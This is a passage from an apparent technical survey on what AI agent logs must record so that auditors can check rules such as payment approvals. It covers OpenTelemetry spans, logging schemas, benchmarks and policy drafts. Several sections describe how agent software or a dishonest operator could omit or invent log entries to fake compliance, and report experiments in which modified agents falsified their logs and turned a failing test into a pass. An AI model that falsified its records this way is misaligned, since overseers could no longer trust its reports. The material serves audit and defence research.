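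Recording how many entries were lost helps in other cases. Suppose the log reads create, fetch, one lost entry, update. The lost entry was either a fetch or an update, and either way no fetch followed an update, so the program has complied so far. Without the number, the program may have made an update and then a fetch in the gap.

Suppose the payments agent finishes a run and leaves the log approve(Acme, 500), pay(Acme, 500), pay(Brandt, 300), pay(Brandt, 450), but some entries from before the first payment are missing.

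| What the log records about the loss | Requirement A |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Inconclusive |
| One entry is missing | Violated, because one approval can't cover both payments to Brandt |
| One entry is missing, and it was a vendor lookup | Violated by both payments to Brandt |

If a log can lose entries of any type without recording how many were lost, the only conclusive verdict that always holds is a violation of Requirement E whose two entries are still in the log. Kushwaha and colleagues also model systems that can lose only certain types of event. If a busy server drops only `read_inbox` entries, none of the six verdicts changes.

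An auditor may also know something about when entries are lost. In *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors*, Dong, Yin and Li (2022) write such knowledge as temporal formulas about the sensors that detect events, then test whether an observer could still detect every fault within a finite number of steps. One assumption they cover is that a failed sensor never recovers. Similarly, an entry from a log's writer shows that none of its earlier entries are missing, but only if the writer can never recover from a failure.

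Another assumption limits how many entries can be lost in a row. Suppose the approval server never loses more than two consecutive entries, and a log contains payments to three different payees but no approvals. If all three payments had been approved, the server would have lost three entries in a row, so at least one payment was not approved.

### Sampling entries and sampling runs

To save storage, a company might keep a random tenth of its log entries. This makes checks like Requirement A nearly useless. Suppose every payment has exactly one approval and the software decides separately whether to keep each entry. When the log contains a payment, there is a 10% chance that it also contains the approval. A monitor that treats the log as complete would wrongly report about 90% of the recorded payments as violations. A monitor that allows for the sampling would return "inconclusive" for all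 of these runs.

The company could still estimate how often its agent breaks the rule. If the software keeps each entry with probability $q$ and a share $u$ of payments had no approval, the share of recorded payments without a recorded approval is

$$1-q(1-u).$$

With $q = 0.1$, this share is 90% for an agent that always complies and 90.2% for an agent that makes 2% of its payments without approval. The company would need about 90,000 recorded payments for this difference to reach two standard errors.

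If the company instead keeps every entry from a random tenth of the runs, each of those runs gets the same verdict as it would with full logging. The company can then calculate the share of unapproved payments directly from those runs.

Sampling runs works only if all the writers keep the same ones. If the agent's software and the approval server each sample a tenth of runs independently, nine out of ten runs in the payment log will lack their approvals. To avoid this, the writers can hash the run identifier and keep a run when the result falls in an agreed range. They must also keep every event that affects many runs, such as a withdrawal of the agent's permission.

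Sampling whole runs misses nine out of ten violations, which is acceptable for estimating the violation rate but not for catching every unapproved payment. To catch them all, the company has to keep every event of the types its requirements use and can sample only the other types.

### What signatures and hash chains protect

An agent's software may also leave out entries because someone designed it to, or because an attacker has changed it. Many systems address this risk with a tamper-evident log, but such a log protects an entry only after the software has written it. A digital signature shows which key signed an entry. In a hash chain, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so changing or deleting an old entry breaks the chain. Whoever controls the log could recompute the whole chain, so another party should hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of a recent hash.

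Zhao proves that they cannot show that a log is complete. As in the earlier proof about approvals, Zhao assumes that independent writers are accurate and that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) can't alter their records. The audited party is assumed to write its own log, which it may sign. It may omit actions from that log but never records one that didn't happen.

An auditor who has only the agent's log can't distinguish a history in which the agent complied from one in which it also made a payment without approval and left it out of the log. The log, its signatures, its hash chain and any checkpoint are the same in both histories. A rule that never gives a wrong conclusive verdict therefore can't report "satisfied" for that log.

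The argument applies whenever an unapproved payment could happen without changing any independent record. A company can make this condition false by ensuring that the bank's records include every payment the agent can make, approved or not.

The premise that the audited party never invents an action doesn't hold for every attacker. An attacker could hide that a payment was unapproved by leaving the payment in the log and inventing an approval for it. Zhao's example avoids this problem because the approvals come from an authorization server that the audited party doesn't control.

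### Comparing the log with an outside record

Dai and colleagues modified aider, a coding assistant, to keep a hash chain over its own log and to falsify that log as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

The researchers also kept a record outside aider. A proxy logged every message between aider and the model, and another component logged every process that started and every file that changed. The researchers compared this record with aider's log, treating anything missing from aider's log as an omission and anything found only there as an invention. The comparison exposed all 28 falsehoods.

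That was the easiest of their tests, because they knew in advance what was false. They also altered 115 records in five formats, and the comparison found 109 of the alterations, including 43 of 44 omissions. But the researchers wrote some of the rules for ignoring harmless differences after reading these records. Without those rules, the comparison also flagged 37 of the 115 originals. They fixed all the rules before a test on 84 new runs. In that test, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for inventions raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records.

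A careful reading of a log can't replace a second record of the run. Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether aider's logs were faithful accounts of the runs, and neither model could tell which logs had something missing. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 logs with an omitted reply unfaithful, but also 5 of the 13 faithful logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro called 8 of the 14 logs with omissions unfaithful, and 11 of the 14 faithful logs.

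An outside record has to cover what the software does as well as what it sends to the model. In another experiment, modified software changed the output of a failing test to a pass before either the model or the log received it. The record of messages therefore contained the same false pass as the log. The record of processes revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed, because it included the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded.

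### Choosing the second writer

The records that Dai and colleagues kept would not be enough for the payments agent, because a bank transfer can happen without starting a process or changing a file on the agent's machine. The second writer should be a component that the event has to pass through. The following table also shows how a dishonest team could make its agent look compliant. It follows from the completeness table above that the team would leave out events that can break compliance and invent events that can restore it.

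| Event | What a dishonest team could do | Possible second writer |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Leave it out (A, B, C, F) | The bank |
| Failed payment | Leave it out (D) | The bank |
| Approval | Invent it (A, B) or leave it out (E) | The authorization server |
| Withdrawal or restoration | Leave out a withdrawal or invent a restoration (C) | The server that manages permissions |
| Notification | Invent it (D) | The message server |
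| Lookup or answer | Invent it (F) | The vendor register's server |
| Request | Leave it out (E) | The system where people sign in and make requests |

Few agents seem to have a second log writer by default. Dai and colleagues had a language model read the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the agent's own software. A model from another vendor also found no such record in any of the 16. Three of the frameworks keep an append-only log, but the agent's own software writes it.

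Once a second record exists, the company can measure how much its log misses. Brömme suggests the ratio

$$C = \frac{M}{N_{\text{expected}}},$$

where $N_{\text{expected}}$ is the number of events that should have an entry and $M$ is the number of those that do. If the bank's records show 40 payments and the agent's log contains 38 of them, $C$ is 0.95. The expected number must not come from the log itself, since 38 payments out of the 38 in the log would always give 1. Even a ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the log is complete, because the agent may have paid from an account that the bank's list doesn't cover.

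The auditor can check the two missing payments against the authorization server's approvals if the bank's records include the payee, amount and time of each. The auditor should also look for payments that appear only in the agent's log, because the bank may never have executed them.

A second writer helps less if the same people control both records. Dai and colleagues therefore compared their record of messages from the 84 runs with copies that the model's provider had kept, and all 708 model calls matched exactly. A bank's records are also outside the company's control, but companies often run their own authorization servers, as in Zhao's email example. An outside auditor may therefore find it easier to rule out a hidden payment than an invented approval.

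## What current tracing formats and benchmark traces record

A company that already runs an agent probably has some records of it, because developers use tracing software to find bugs and slow steps. This software writes spans, which are entries for single operations, such as a call to a model or a tool. Each span has a name, a start time, an end time, a status and named fields called attributes. It also has its own identifier, the identifier of the operation that encloses it (its parent), and a trace identifier shared by every span in the same tree.

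OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common names for spans and attributes, so that one company's software can read another's records. Under its conventions for generative AI (GenAI), the payments agent could produce the spans in the following table, which omits most model calls.

| Span | Parent | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent payments` | none | 09:00:00 | 09:01:10 |
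| `chat`, with the model's name | `invoke_agent` | 09:00:00 | 09:00:04 |
| `execute_tool lookup_vendor` | `invoke_agent` | 09:00:04 | 09:00:05 |
| `execute_tool request_approval` | `invoke_agent` | 09:00:08 | 09:00:48 |
| `execute_tool send_payment` | `invoke_agent` | 09:00:52 | 09:00:53 |

A span's parent is the operation that contains it, which may not be the event that led to it. Here the approval and the payment have the same parent, so the tree doesn't show which came first, but the timestamps do, because the same software recorded them for both spans and the approval call ended before the payment started. If the approval is in a separate trace from the day before, the two spans are connected only if a developer adds a link between them, which OpenTelemetry allows.

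A span combines the start and end of a call in one entry, and the standard software sends it only after the call has ended. If the process crashes while the bank is handling a payment, the payment may leave no span. One clue to the crash is that the log contains tool spans whose parent is missing, because the `invoke_agent` span hadn't ended either.

### The fields of a tool call

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives every attribute a requirement level. The attributes of a tool span that matter most for temporal requirements are opt-in, so software records them only when someone turns them on.

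| Attribute | Content | Level |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | Required |
| `error.type` | A class of error, such as `timeout` | Required if the call ended in an error |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | The tool's name | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | The call's identifier | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | The arguments | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | What the tool returned | Opt-in |

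The span's name also includes the tool's name. Greptime (2026), a database company that tracks the conventions, reports that this became mandatory in version 1.41.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* puts the agent's identifier, name and version on the `invoke_agent` span, along with a conversation identifier, and requires each when it is available or applicable. The attribute table for tool spans includes none of the four. To find out which agent made a payment, a monitor has to follow parent identifiers from the payment's tool span up to the `invoke_agent` span, and it can't do this if the `invoke_agent` span is lost.

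Arguments and results can also appear on the spans for model calls. Two more opt-in attributes hold the messages the model received, including tools' responses, and the messages it produced, including proposed tool calls. If all the opt-in attributes are turned on, the log has the proposed arguments on one span and the executed arguments on another. An auditor could compare them and detect the substitution in Gurram's experiment, where the software replaced London with Manchester. If a user types an approval into the chat, only the message attributes can record it.

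OpenTelemetry tells software to leave out instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and recording a reference to it on the span. But OpenTelemetry's guidance has only a "TODO" in place of the explanation of how to write that reference, so a monitor may need custom code for each company's storage.

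Traces may also lack detail about failed calls, because OpenTelemetry defines the result attribute as what a *successful* execution returned. A rejected payment may therefore leave only an error type, which is enough to establish that the payment failed if the type distinguishes a rejection from a timeout. Requirement D is harder to check when `send_payment` returns a normal response containing the text "rejected", because the span has no error and the default settings drop the text.

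### No place for an approval or a withdrawal

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the attributes that the project has moved to a separate GenAI repository. They cover token counts, model settings, evaluation scores and tool calls, but none is for an approval, a permission change or the person an agent acts for. An approval gets a span if the agent requests it through a tool such as `request_approval`. If an administrator withdraws a permission in a separate console, there is no tool call and therefore no span.

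TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* explains this by the purpose of the format. The conventions suit a developer debugging an agent, while an auditor who wants to trace a delegation or confirm human oversight needs evidence of approvals and authorization. The explanation fits the choice of fields, since a developer diagnosing a slow agent needs times and token counts far more often than a record of who approved its actions. Agentao, the agent runtime discussed earlier, has a different purpose and records a permission decision for each executed call.

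OpenTelemetry permits custom operation names when none of its predefined names applies, so a company's permission server could record a withdrawal as a span called `withdraw_permission`. Other companies' monitors would need a mapping to recognize the name.

The format could also change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to the new repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that on August 21, 2026, this repository still marked the conventions as "Development" and had no official release. Greptime lists GenAI changes in each version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the attribute that identifies the model's provider and, in 1.38, new details of tool calls. Software written for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep its old format until a user switches it. Two components of one agent system can therefore use different names for the same thing,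 so a log should record which version each component followed.

Products also differ in how closely they follow the conventions. Honeycomb, which sells software for analyzing traces, explains how to rename attributes that don't conform, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as its example. Claude Code can send OpenTelemetry data and sets many of the GenAI attributes itself, including the tool name and conversation identifier. With only those two attributes, a monitor can separate conversations and check the order of tool calls in each, but it can't match an approval to a payment.

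### Default and full recording

The next table applies both settings to the payments agent. It covers finished runs with at least one approval call and one payment. The assumptions are that every approval and payment goes through the agent's tools, that no span is lost, and that the tools report every failure as an error. "Full" means that all opt-in attributes are on and the tools' arguments and responses name the payee, the amount and the payment.

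| | Default recording | Full recording |
|---|---|---|
| A | Violated if a payment came before the first approval call, otherwise inconclusive | Conclusive |
| B | As for A, and also violated if every earlier approval call ended over 24 hours before a payment | Conclusive, unless the 24-hour limit falls within the time the approver took to answer |
| C | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| D | Satisfied if no payment ended in an error, violated if the bank rejected one and no `notify_user` call followed, otherwise inconclusive | Conclusive, unless a payment timed out and the agent didn't report it |
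| E | Inconclusive | Inconclusive, unless the tools' arguments and responses identify both people |
| F | Violated if a payment came before the first vendor lookup, otherwise inconclusive | Conclusive |

Default recording can expose a careless agent, such as one that pays before asking anyone, but it can never confirm that a payment complied with Requirement A, B, C or F. In the earlier pair of runs, someone approves 500 euros for Acme and the agent pays either Acme or Brandt. Default recording produces the same spans for both runs, and it also omits the amounts, which the log in that example included.

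Full recording works well for Requirement F. The lookup's arguments and result are attributes of the same span, so the monitor can always match a lookup to its answer. If an attacker plants an account number in an email, the number appears in the result of `read_inbox`, not in the result of `lookup_vendor`.

Turning on more content doesn't help with Requirement C, because no attribute exists for the missing permission data. The company would have to add a span for each permission change and a snapshot of the permissions at the start of the log. For Requirement E, it would have to add the signed-in identities of the requester and approver.

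### What three benchmarks record

Researchers usually test monitors on recorded runs from a benchmark. Kekatos and colleagues audited the three collections of attacks they had used to test their own monitor and counted the runs or records that contain each kind of information.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
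| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Real timestamps | none | none | none |
| Structured state | none | none | none |
| Whether the action can be undone | none | none | none |

Structured state means values such as a balance or a permission before and after a call. The collections in the bottom three rows can't be used to test Requirement B, because they don't record times, or Requirement C, because they record neither permission states nor permission changes.

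The percentages in the upper rows are harder to interpret because they are shares of all runs. A run in which the agent only reads a calendar has no payee to record, so the 38.8% doesn't mean that AgentDojo failed to record a payee in the other runs. Its recordings keep the name and arguments of every tool call. The 4.6% for confirmations in AgentDojo is also odd, because its users never get a turn to answer a proposal, and the paper doesn't explain what counted as a confirmation.

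Some records contain enough detail for a more specific rule. In one unsafe R-Judge record, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without consent. The generic obligations miss this because their keywords count "grant" as a sign of approval, not as a risky action. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that permanent access requires earlier consent, and the monitor reported a violation. The violation disappeared when they added consent to the record. But R-Judge has only 30 records about connected devices, too few to measure how well such rules work.

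The researchers also generated 1,400 artificial logs that contain the missing approvals and times. The monitor gave the right verdict on all of them, including those just inside or outside a time limit. Because the researchers wrote these logs to fit the same policies the monitor checked, the perfect score shows that the monitor implements the operators correctly, but it isn't evidence of how the monitor would perform on attacks against real agents.

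The most useful new benchmark would probably combine τ-bench's conversations, in which users often confirm changes, with AgentDojo's labels for successful attacks. Rules about approvals could then be tested on attacks, which none of these collections currently allows. Checking Requirement B would still require adding timestamps.

### Adding fields in five steps

To test what a monitor could do with the information the audit found missing, Kekatos and colleagues hid fields in AgentDojo's banking runs and restored them in steps. Each level in the table includes everything in the levels above it. The percentages are the shares of successful attacks and of benign runs that the policy flags.

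| Level | What it adds | Policy | Attacks | Benign | Fooled by a planted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Type of action | Flag every payment | 79.2% | 44.0% | not applicable |
| R1 | Payee | Flag payments to unfamiliar accounts | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| R2 | Trustworthy provenance | The same, but trust only answers to lookups | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| R3 | Approval identifier | Require an approval for the payment | impossible to evaluate | | |
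| R4 | Times and state | Rules with time limits or permissions | impossible to evaluate | | |

Adding the payee raises the ratio of the two rates from 1.80 to 2.92, so a flag becomes better evidence of an attack. The step from R1 to R2 matters only under attack, as in the experiment with planted lines. The researchers had nothing to restore at R3 and R4 because the runs contain no approval calls or timestamps, so the experiment measured only the other three levels.

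The table adds fields in a fixed order, with times last, so it leaves out some combinations. For example, a monitor could check a limit of two payments in six hours using only action types and times. Timestamps can therefore be useful even in a log without approvals, provenance or payees.

For the payments agent, R2 is roughly what Requirement F needs. R3 would help with Requirement A if the approval identifier can be used to look up a payee and an amount. R4 would help with Requirements B and C. No step adds the outcome of a call or the identities of the people involved, so Requirements D and E could not be checked even at R4.

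### The twelve-field schema and the Agent Flight Recorder

Kekatos and colleagues use these gaps to derive a schema, which they call minimal, with twelve fields for each event. Four fields describe the call itself (`tool`, `action`, `object` and `recipient`), and three give its context (`actor`, `session_id` and `timestamp`). Two record the state before and after the call (`state_before` and `state_after`), two record provenance (`source` and `trust_domain`), and the last is `approval_id`. The paper doesn't define every field, so what the fields record depends largely on the company that fills them in.

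*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) is motivated by disputes after an accident, such as whether a person approved the command that deleted a database. Its eight fields are larger and record one action from proposal to result.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | Which guardrails checked the call, their verdicts and the policy version |
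| Human approval | Whether someone approved, who, when, and the prompt that person saw |
| Execution | The call that ran, with its exact parameters |
| Effects | The return value, change of state, external response or error |
| Context provenance | The sources and earlier tool outputs used, and the environment, such as test or production |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent, its tools and its packages |
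| Delegation provenance | The requesting agent, its parent event and the scope of its authority |

Each entry also has a sequence number, a timestamp and the identity of the recorder. The intent field excludes the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning records differ between models and because providers may forbid logging them. All six requirements can be checked without the reasoning.

Neither schema as published suffices for all six requirements.

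| | Twelve fields | Eight fields |
|---|---|---|
| A | No, because no field holds the amount | Yes |
| B | No, for the same reason | Yes, except near the 24-hour limit if the clocks differ |
| C | Yes, if the state includes the permission to pay | Only if a guardrail checks the permission |
| D | No, because no field holds the outcome of a call | Yes, once something shows that the run has ended, except after an unresolved timeout |
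| E | Only if the log links each payment to a person's request | The approver is there, but the requester may be missing |
| F | Only if the monitor can trust `source` | Yes |

The twelve-field schema has no field for the amount, so a log may not show whether a payment matched its approval. Suppose someone approves 300 euros for Acme under approval 17, and the agent pays Acme 500 euros and cites approval 17. The entries are the same as if the approval had been for 500 euros. The company could put the amount in `object`, or let the payment server assign an approval identifier only when the amounts match. The paper says that an approval should apply to an exact payee and amount, so the omission looks like an oversight.

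The state fields are the schema's main strength. If the payment's `state_before` contains the agent's permission, the monitor can check Requirement C by reading one entry, without a snapshot or a complete history of permission withdrawals. The value must come from the server that manages permissions and be current when the payment starts.

The flight recorder records the agent's actions, so it has no entry for an administrator's withdrawal of permission. It also records each guardrail's verdict, but this settles Requirement C only for someone who trusts that the guardrail checked the permission correctly. For Requirement E, the delegation field links a sub-agent to the main agent. The log can link the sub-agent to Dana or Erik only if the main agent's own entries identify the person who asked.

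For Requirement F, the flight recorder stores the lookup's payee and answer in the same entry. In the twelve-field schema, `source` could point to that lookup, but the schema has no dedicated field for a tool's response, so the monitor would have to accept the pointer without checking it.

The eight fields are enough to check these requirements only if the auditor can read them. By default, the recorder encrypts the contents and stores them separately from the log, which holds hashes and a few readable details such as the tool name and timestamp. Without keys, an auditor can reach roughly the same verdicts as with OpenTelemetry's default settings. But the readable tool names let the auditor list every `send_payment` entry and ask for the key to each one, so the operator can't choose to disclose only the approved payments. This works only for payments that reached the recorder, and Bindschaedler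 and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals.

The researchers also tested whether separate fields make a log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for guardrail checks in a plain log returned 79 entries, one of them relevant, while a query on the policy field returned only the relevant entry. A text search for the delegation behind a destructive action returned 13 entries, one of them relevant. The researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, so the size of the difference means little, but a monitor that has to find approvals by text search also gets irrelevant matches.

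### Are the missing fields cheap?

Kekatos and colleagues say that recording their fields adds little overhead because the software already has all of them when it calls a tool, but they didn't measure this. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how long their recorder takes per entry in artificial runs of 10,000 events. Each row of the table adds to the one above it.

| Recorder | Median | Slowest 1% take at least | Size of an entry |
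|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text in JSON format | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 bytes |
| Eight fields in a binary format | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 bytes |
| Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 bytes |
| One summary hash per 100 entries | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 bytes |
| Signed copy of that hash for a public blockchain | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 bytes |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds per entry. Compared with plain logging, it adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, though the paper's summary gives the 48-microsecond total as the added time. The eight fields take less time to write than the plain text, but the researchers changed the format along with the fields, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. The hash chain takes most of the time. The slow entries occur when the recorder closes a batch of 100, which it could do in the background.

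A small check on real data showed a similar pattern. On 38 events from five runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, plain logging took 2.4 microseconds and the full recorder added about 14. Those runs contained no approvals or delegations, the entries that matter most here.

Nian and colleagues report a much larger overhead in *Auditable Agents*, a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, which is about 170 times the flight recorder's 48 microseconds. The two figures come from different systems, so neither can be used to predict the overhead of a third. Over 10,000 actions, the overhead would total 83 seconds at the higher figure and about half a second at the lower. Even 83 seconds is a small delay for the agents Bindschaedler and colleagues have in mind, which make thousands of calls over hours or days.

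Checking the log also takes little time and memory. In tests by Kekatos and colleagues, the monitor processed at least 52,000 events per second and used at most 14 megabytes of memory.

These measurements support the claim that writing the fields adds little overhead. They don't include the work of obtaining the values, which is harder than writing them for several of the twelve fields.

- `timestamp`, `tool` and `session_id` are at hand, as Kekatos and colleagues say.
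- `state_before` and `state_after` can require two extra requests to another server. If each takes 50 milliseconds, they add 100 milliseconds to every call, and the permission may still change between the first request and the payment.
- `source` requires the software to work out where the model got an account number. It can search earlier responses for the number, but two of them may contain it.
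- `trust_domain` requires someone to decide in advance which tools return text that an attacker could have written.
- `approval_id` requires an approval, and the agent may have to wait minutes or hours for a person to give one.

A company can avoid some of this work by recording state only for actions whose requirements depend on it. For the payments agent, it needs to record the permission state before `send_payment`, but not before the agent reads its inbox.

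Storage also depends on the length of tool responses, as well as the number of fields. At 512 bytes each, 10,000 entries take about five megabytes, but an entry of that size can't hold a long tool response. If `read_inbox` returns 50 kilobytes of email, the full text takes about a hundred times as much space as the average entry in this test.

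## Proposals for activity logs, and the costs of recording

Detailed logs create a privacy risk, which is a bigger problem than storing them. Tool responses contain other people's emails, names and account numbers, which everyone with access to the log can read. Anyone who proposes agent logs therefore has to say who would hold them and how much they would contain.

### The 2024 visibility proposal

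*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three ways to increase "visibility", meaning information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used.

An agent identifier shows that an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. In a request to a bank, for example, the identifier could be a header. It can point to an "agent card" that lists the agent's tools, its permissions and the people responsible for it. If people report a scam, a regulator could match the identifier on the transactions to the agent's card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

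Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen and can pause or block them. It doesn't require stored logs, just as a messaging service can delete harmful messages without keeping a copy of every chat. But it finds only problems the monitor can detect at that moment, so it works best for clear rules, such as a limit on which tools an agent may use.

Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can work out how an incident happened. Deployers, which run agents and offer them to users, would hold one set of logs, and the providers of tools and services would hold another. If the payments company gets its agent from a vendor, the vendor's log would contain the lookups and proposed payments, and the bank's log would contain the transfers. The bank's log would be the independent record needed to find payments missing from the vendor's log. Neither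 log would show that an administrator had withdrawn the agent's permission on the company's own server, so checking Requirement C would also require records from the company.

The level of detail could range from summaries or samples to everything the agent does, depending on the risk. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest that agents that trade on financial markets might face monitoring at least as strict as human traders face. Some logs would also have to outlast the agent. A biased hiring agent may do harm that shows only across many decisions over a long period, and by then a second agent may have taken over its work, in which case investigators would need both agents' logs.

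Chan and colleagues propose a list of options and don't call for anyone to adopt them immediately. The least detailed logs would be little use for checking the six requirements, since a summary such as "paid 12 invoices" doesn't show whether anyone approved them.

### Agents without a deployer

Someone can also download a model and run an agent without a deployer. Chan and colleagues suggest two other places where visibility measures could apply.

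Companies that rent out computing power could identify customers running agents on a large scale and ask them for proof that they keep logs or use identifiers. This would probably miss a single company's payments agent, which uses too little computing power to stand out.

The second is the tools and services that agents need. A bank could refuse requests from agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer. An agent could avoid this check by using the bank's website as a person would, so the bank might have to require proof of human identity for risky actions. Even if no agent avoids it, the bank's log contains only what reaches the bank. An auditor could use the log to list a self-run agent's payments, but would need other records to find the approvals and vendor lookups.

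Both methods could concentrate power. A few companies supply most rented computing power, and Chan and colleagues warn that if these companies monitored their customers, they would in effect be monitoring much of society. If useful services admit only agents from certified deployers, users may have to accept whatever logging those deployers impose. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and free tools for adding identifiers, and possibly requiring identifiers only for high-risk services.

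### What has followed

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) makes visibility one of three principles for governing agents, along with inclusivity and liability. Kolt, who also worked on the 2024 proposal, warns that monitoring may not be effective when agents make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale beyond human capacity.

Much of the later technical work consists of drafts for internet standards. The authentication draft by Kasselman and colleagues has gone furthest, since an IETF working group adopted it and replaced it with its own version in September 2026. In another draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that auditing must treat authorization as a state that changes over time, which is also necessary for Requirement C. Under their architecture, every participant writes its own audit records and passes on the context that links them,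 and an independent third party can also keep a log.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard entry format, aimed partly at the EU's rules. Its mandatory fields cover the agent's identity, the class of action, the outcome and a level of trust. The outcome field would help with Requirement D, but the experiments on recorded attacks showed that the class of action alone would not be enough for Requirement A.

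Published descriptions of agents cover logging much better than they cover what happens after someone finds a problem. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37. Only six made clear where someone could intervene before an action took effect, two described recovery from a wrong action, and one described how a person could challenge an action. The sample isn't representative, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and a system may have controls that its documentation leaves out.

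### Three texts and six requirements

A company that wants to know what it should record can now look to a law, a draft standard and international guidance.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Zhao reports that the duty applies from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, and one that pays suppliers' invoices may not be. The logs should help people identify risks and monitor the system in operation, but Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. Under that wording, a compliant log could be enough to check all six requirements on the payments agent, or none of them. Two standards on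 AI logging, one international and one European, were close to completion in September 2026 and may be more specific.

The IETF draft of July 2026 is more concrete. Kasselman and colleagues require every audit event to record at least the following.

- The agent's authenticated identifier
- The user or system it acts for, if there is one
- The resource or tool
- The action requested and the authorization decision
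- The time and an identifier that links related requests
- Any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- Any revocation or other corrective step, and its cause

The guidance was developed from a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes. It also recommends logging reasoning traces, including rejected plans, which are not needed to check any of the six requirements.

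The table shows what a reader could determine from a log containing only the fields that each text lists, assuming that no entries are missing or false. It applies to finished runs with at least one approval and one payment.

| | IETF draft's minimum fields | Singapore guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A | Usually inconclusive, because the payee and amount are missing | Conclusive, if approvals go through a logged tool |
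| B | Usually inconclusive, for the same reason | Conclusive only if the log also has times |
| C | Conclusive, if the log starts with a snapshot of the permissions and new grants count as restorations | Inconclusive, because permission changes are missing |
| D | Inconclusive, because the outcome is missing | Conclusive, except after an unresolved timeout |
| E | Inconclusive, because the approver is missing | Conclusive only if the log also identifies both people |
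| F | Usually inconclusive, because the account number is missing | Conclusive, if each output is linked to its call |

The two lists complement each other. The IETF draft is about authorization, so it covers revocations, for which the tracing conventions have no field. The Singapore guidance covers the content of calls and responses. It also covers identity, under a separate principle, so a company that followed all of the guidance might be able to check Requirement E too.

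### The action without its arguments

Zhao criticizes the IETF's minimum fields for including the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. Zhao was criticizing the working group's September version, but the list in the July draft has the same gap. An entry could satisfy the list by recording that the payments agent, acting for Dana, asked to use `send_payment` at 10:02 and that the server allowed it. The entry would be the same whether the money went to Acme or to Brandt.

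The field that links related requests can show that an approval and a payment belong together, but not that their amounts match. The approval identifier in the twelve-field schema has the same limitation.

The draft doesn't define "action requested", so the phrase could include the arguments. The same section requires companies to be able to reconstruct what the agent did after execution, and recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of calls and resulting actions. It's hard to see how a company could do that for a payment without knowing who received the money. So Zhao is right about the list, but a company that recorded only the listed fields would arguably break the reconstruction requirement. But the list is much easier to test than a general duty to reconstruct behavior, and software makers are likely to build what they can test. Zhao suggests that the minimum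 fields include the exact arguments an approval covers.

Privacy may be one good reason to keep the list short. Elsewhere in the draft, Kasselman and colleagues tell companies to put as little personal data as possible in authorization tokens, and to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the full token. They don't say they left out arguments for privacy, but arguments contain much of the sensitive data.

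### What a complete log exposes

To record everything the payments agent does, the company would have to keep every email that `read_inbox` returns. An email about an invoice may also mention an employee's illness or discuss an unannounced merger. The vendor register contains the bank details of self-employed suppliers. To check Requirement E, the log must identify who requested and approved each payment. If those entries also included times, a manager could use them to measure how quickly each employee works. Shi and DiFranzo cite research in which record-keeping for accountability raised concerns about surveillance and met resistance.

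Business customers have already asked for less logging. Chan and colleagues found that some cloud providers offered language models without stored logs, as long as the provider could monitor for abuse in real time. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

Governments and deployers could also misuse the records. An agent's activities are easier to watch than a person's because they pass through its deployer, while a person's are spread over many places. Chan and colleagues argue that if people hand over enough of their shopping, correspondence and banking to agents, information about the agents will also reveal information about their users.

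The log is also valuable to thieves. Someone who steals a year of payment entries learns which suppliers the company pays, how much they usually charge and who approves the invoices, which is most of the information needed to write a convincing false invoice. Google's guidance on securing agents advises protecting logs separately because they can contain sensitive parameters and user inputs.

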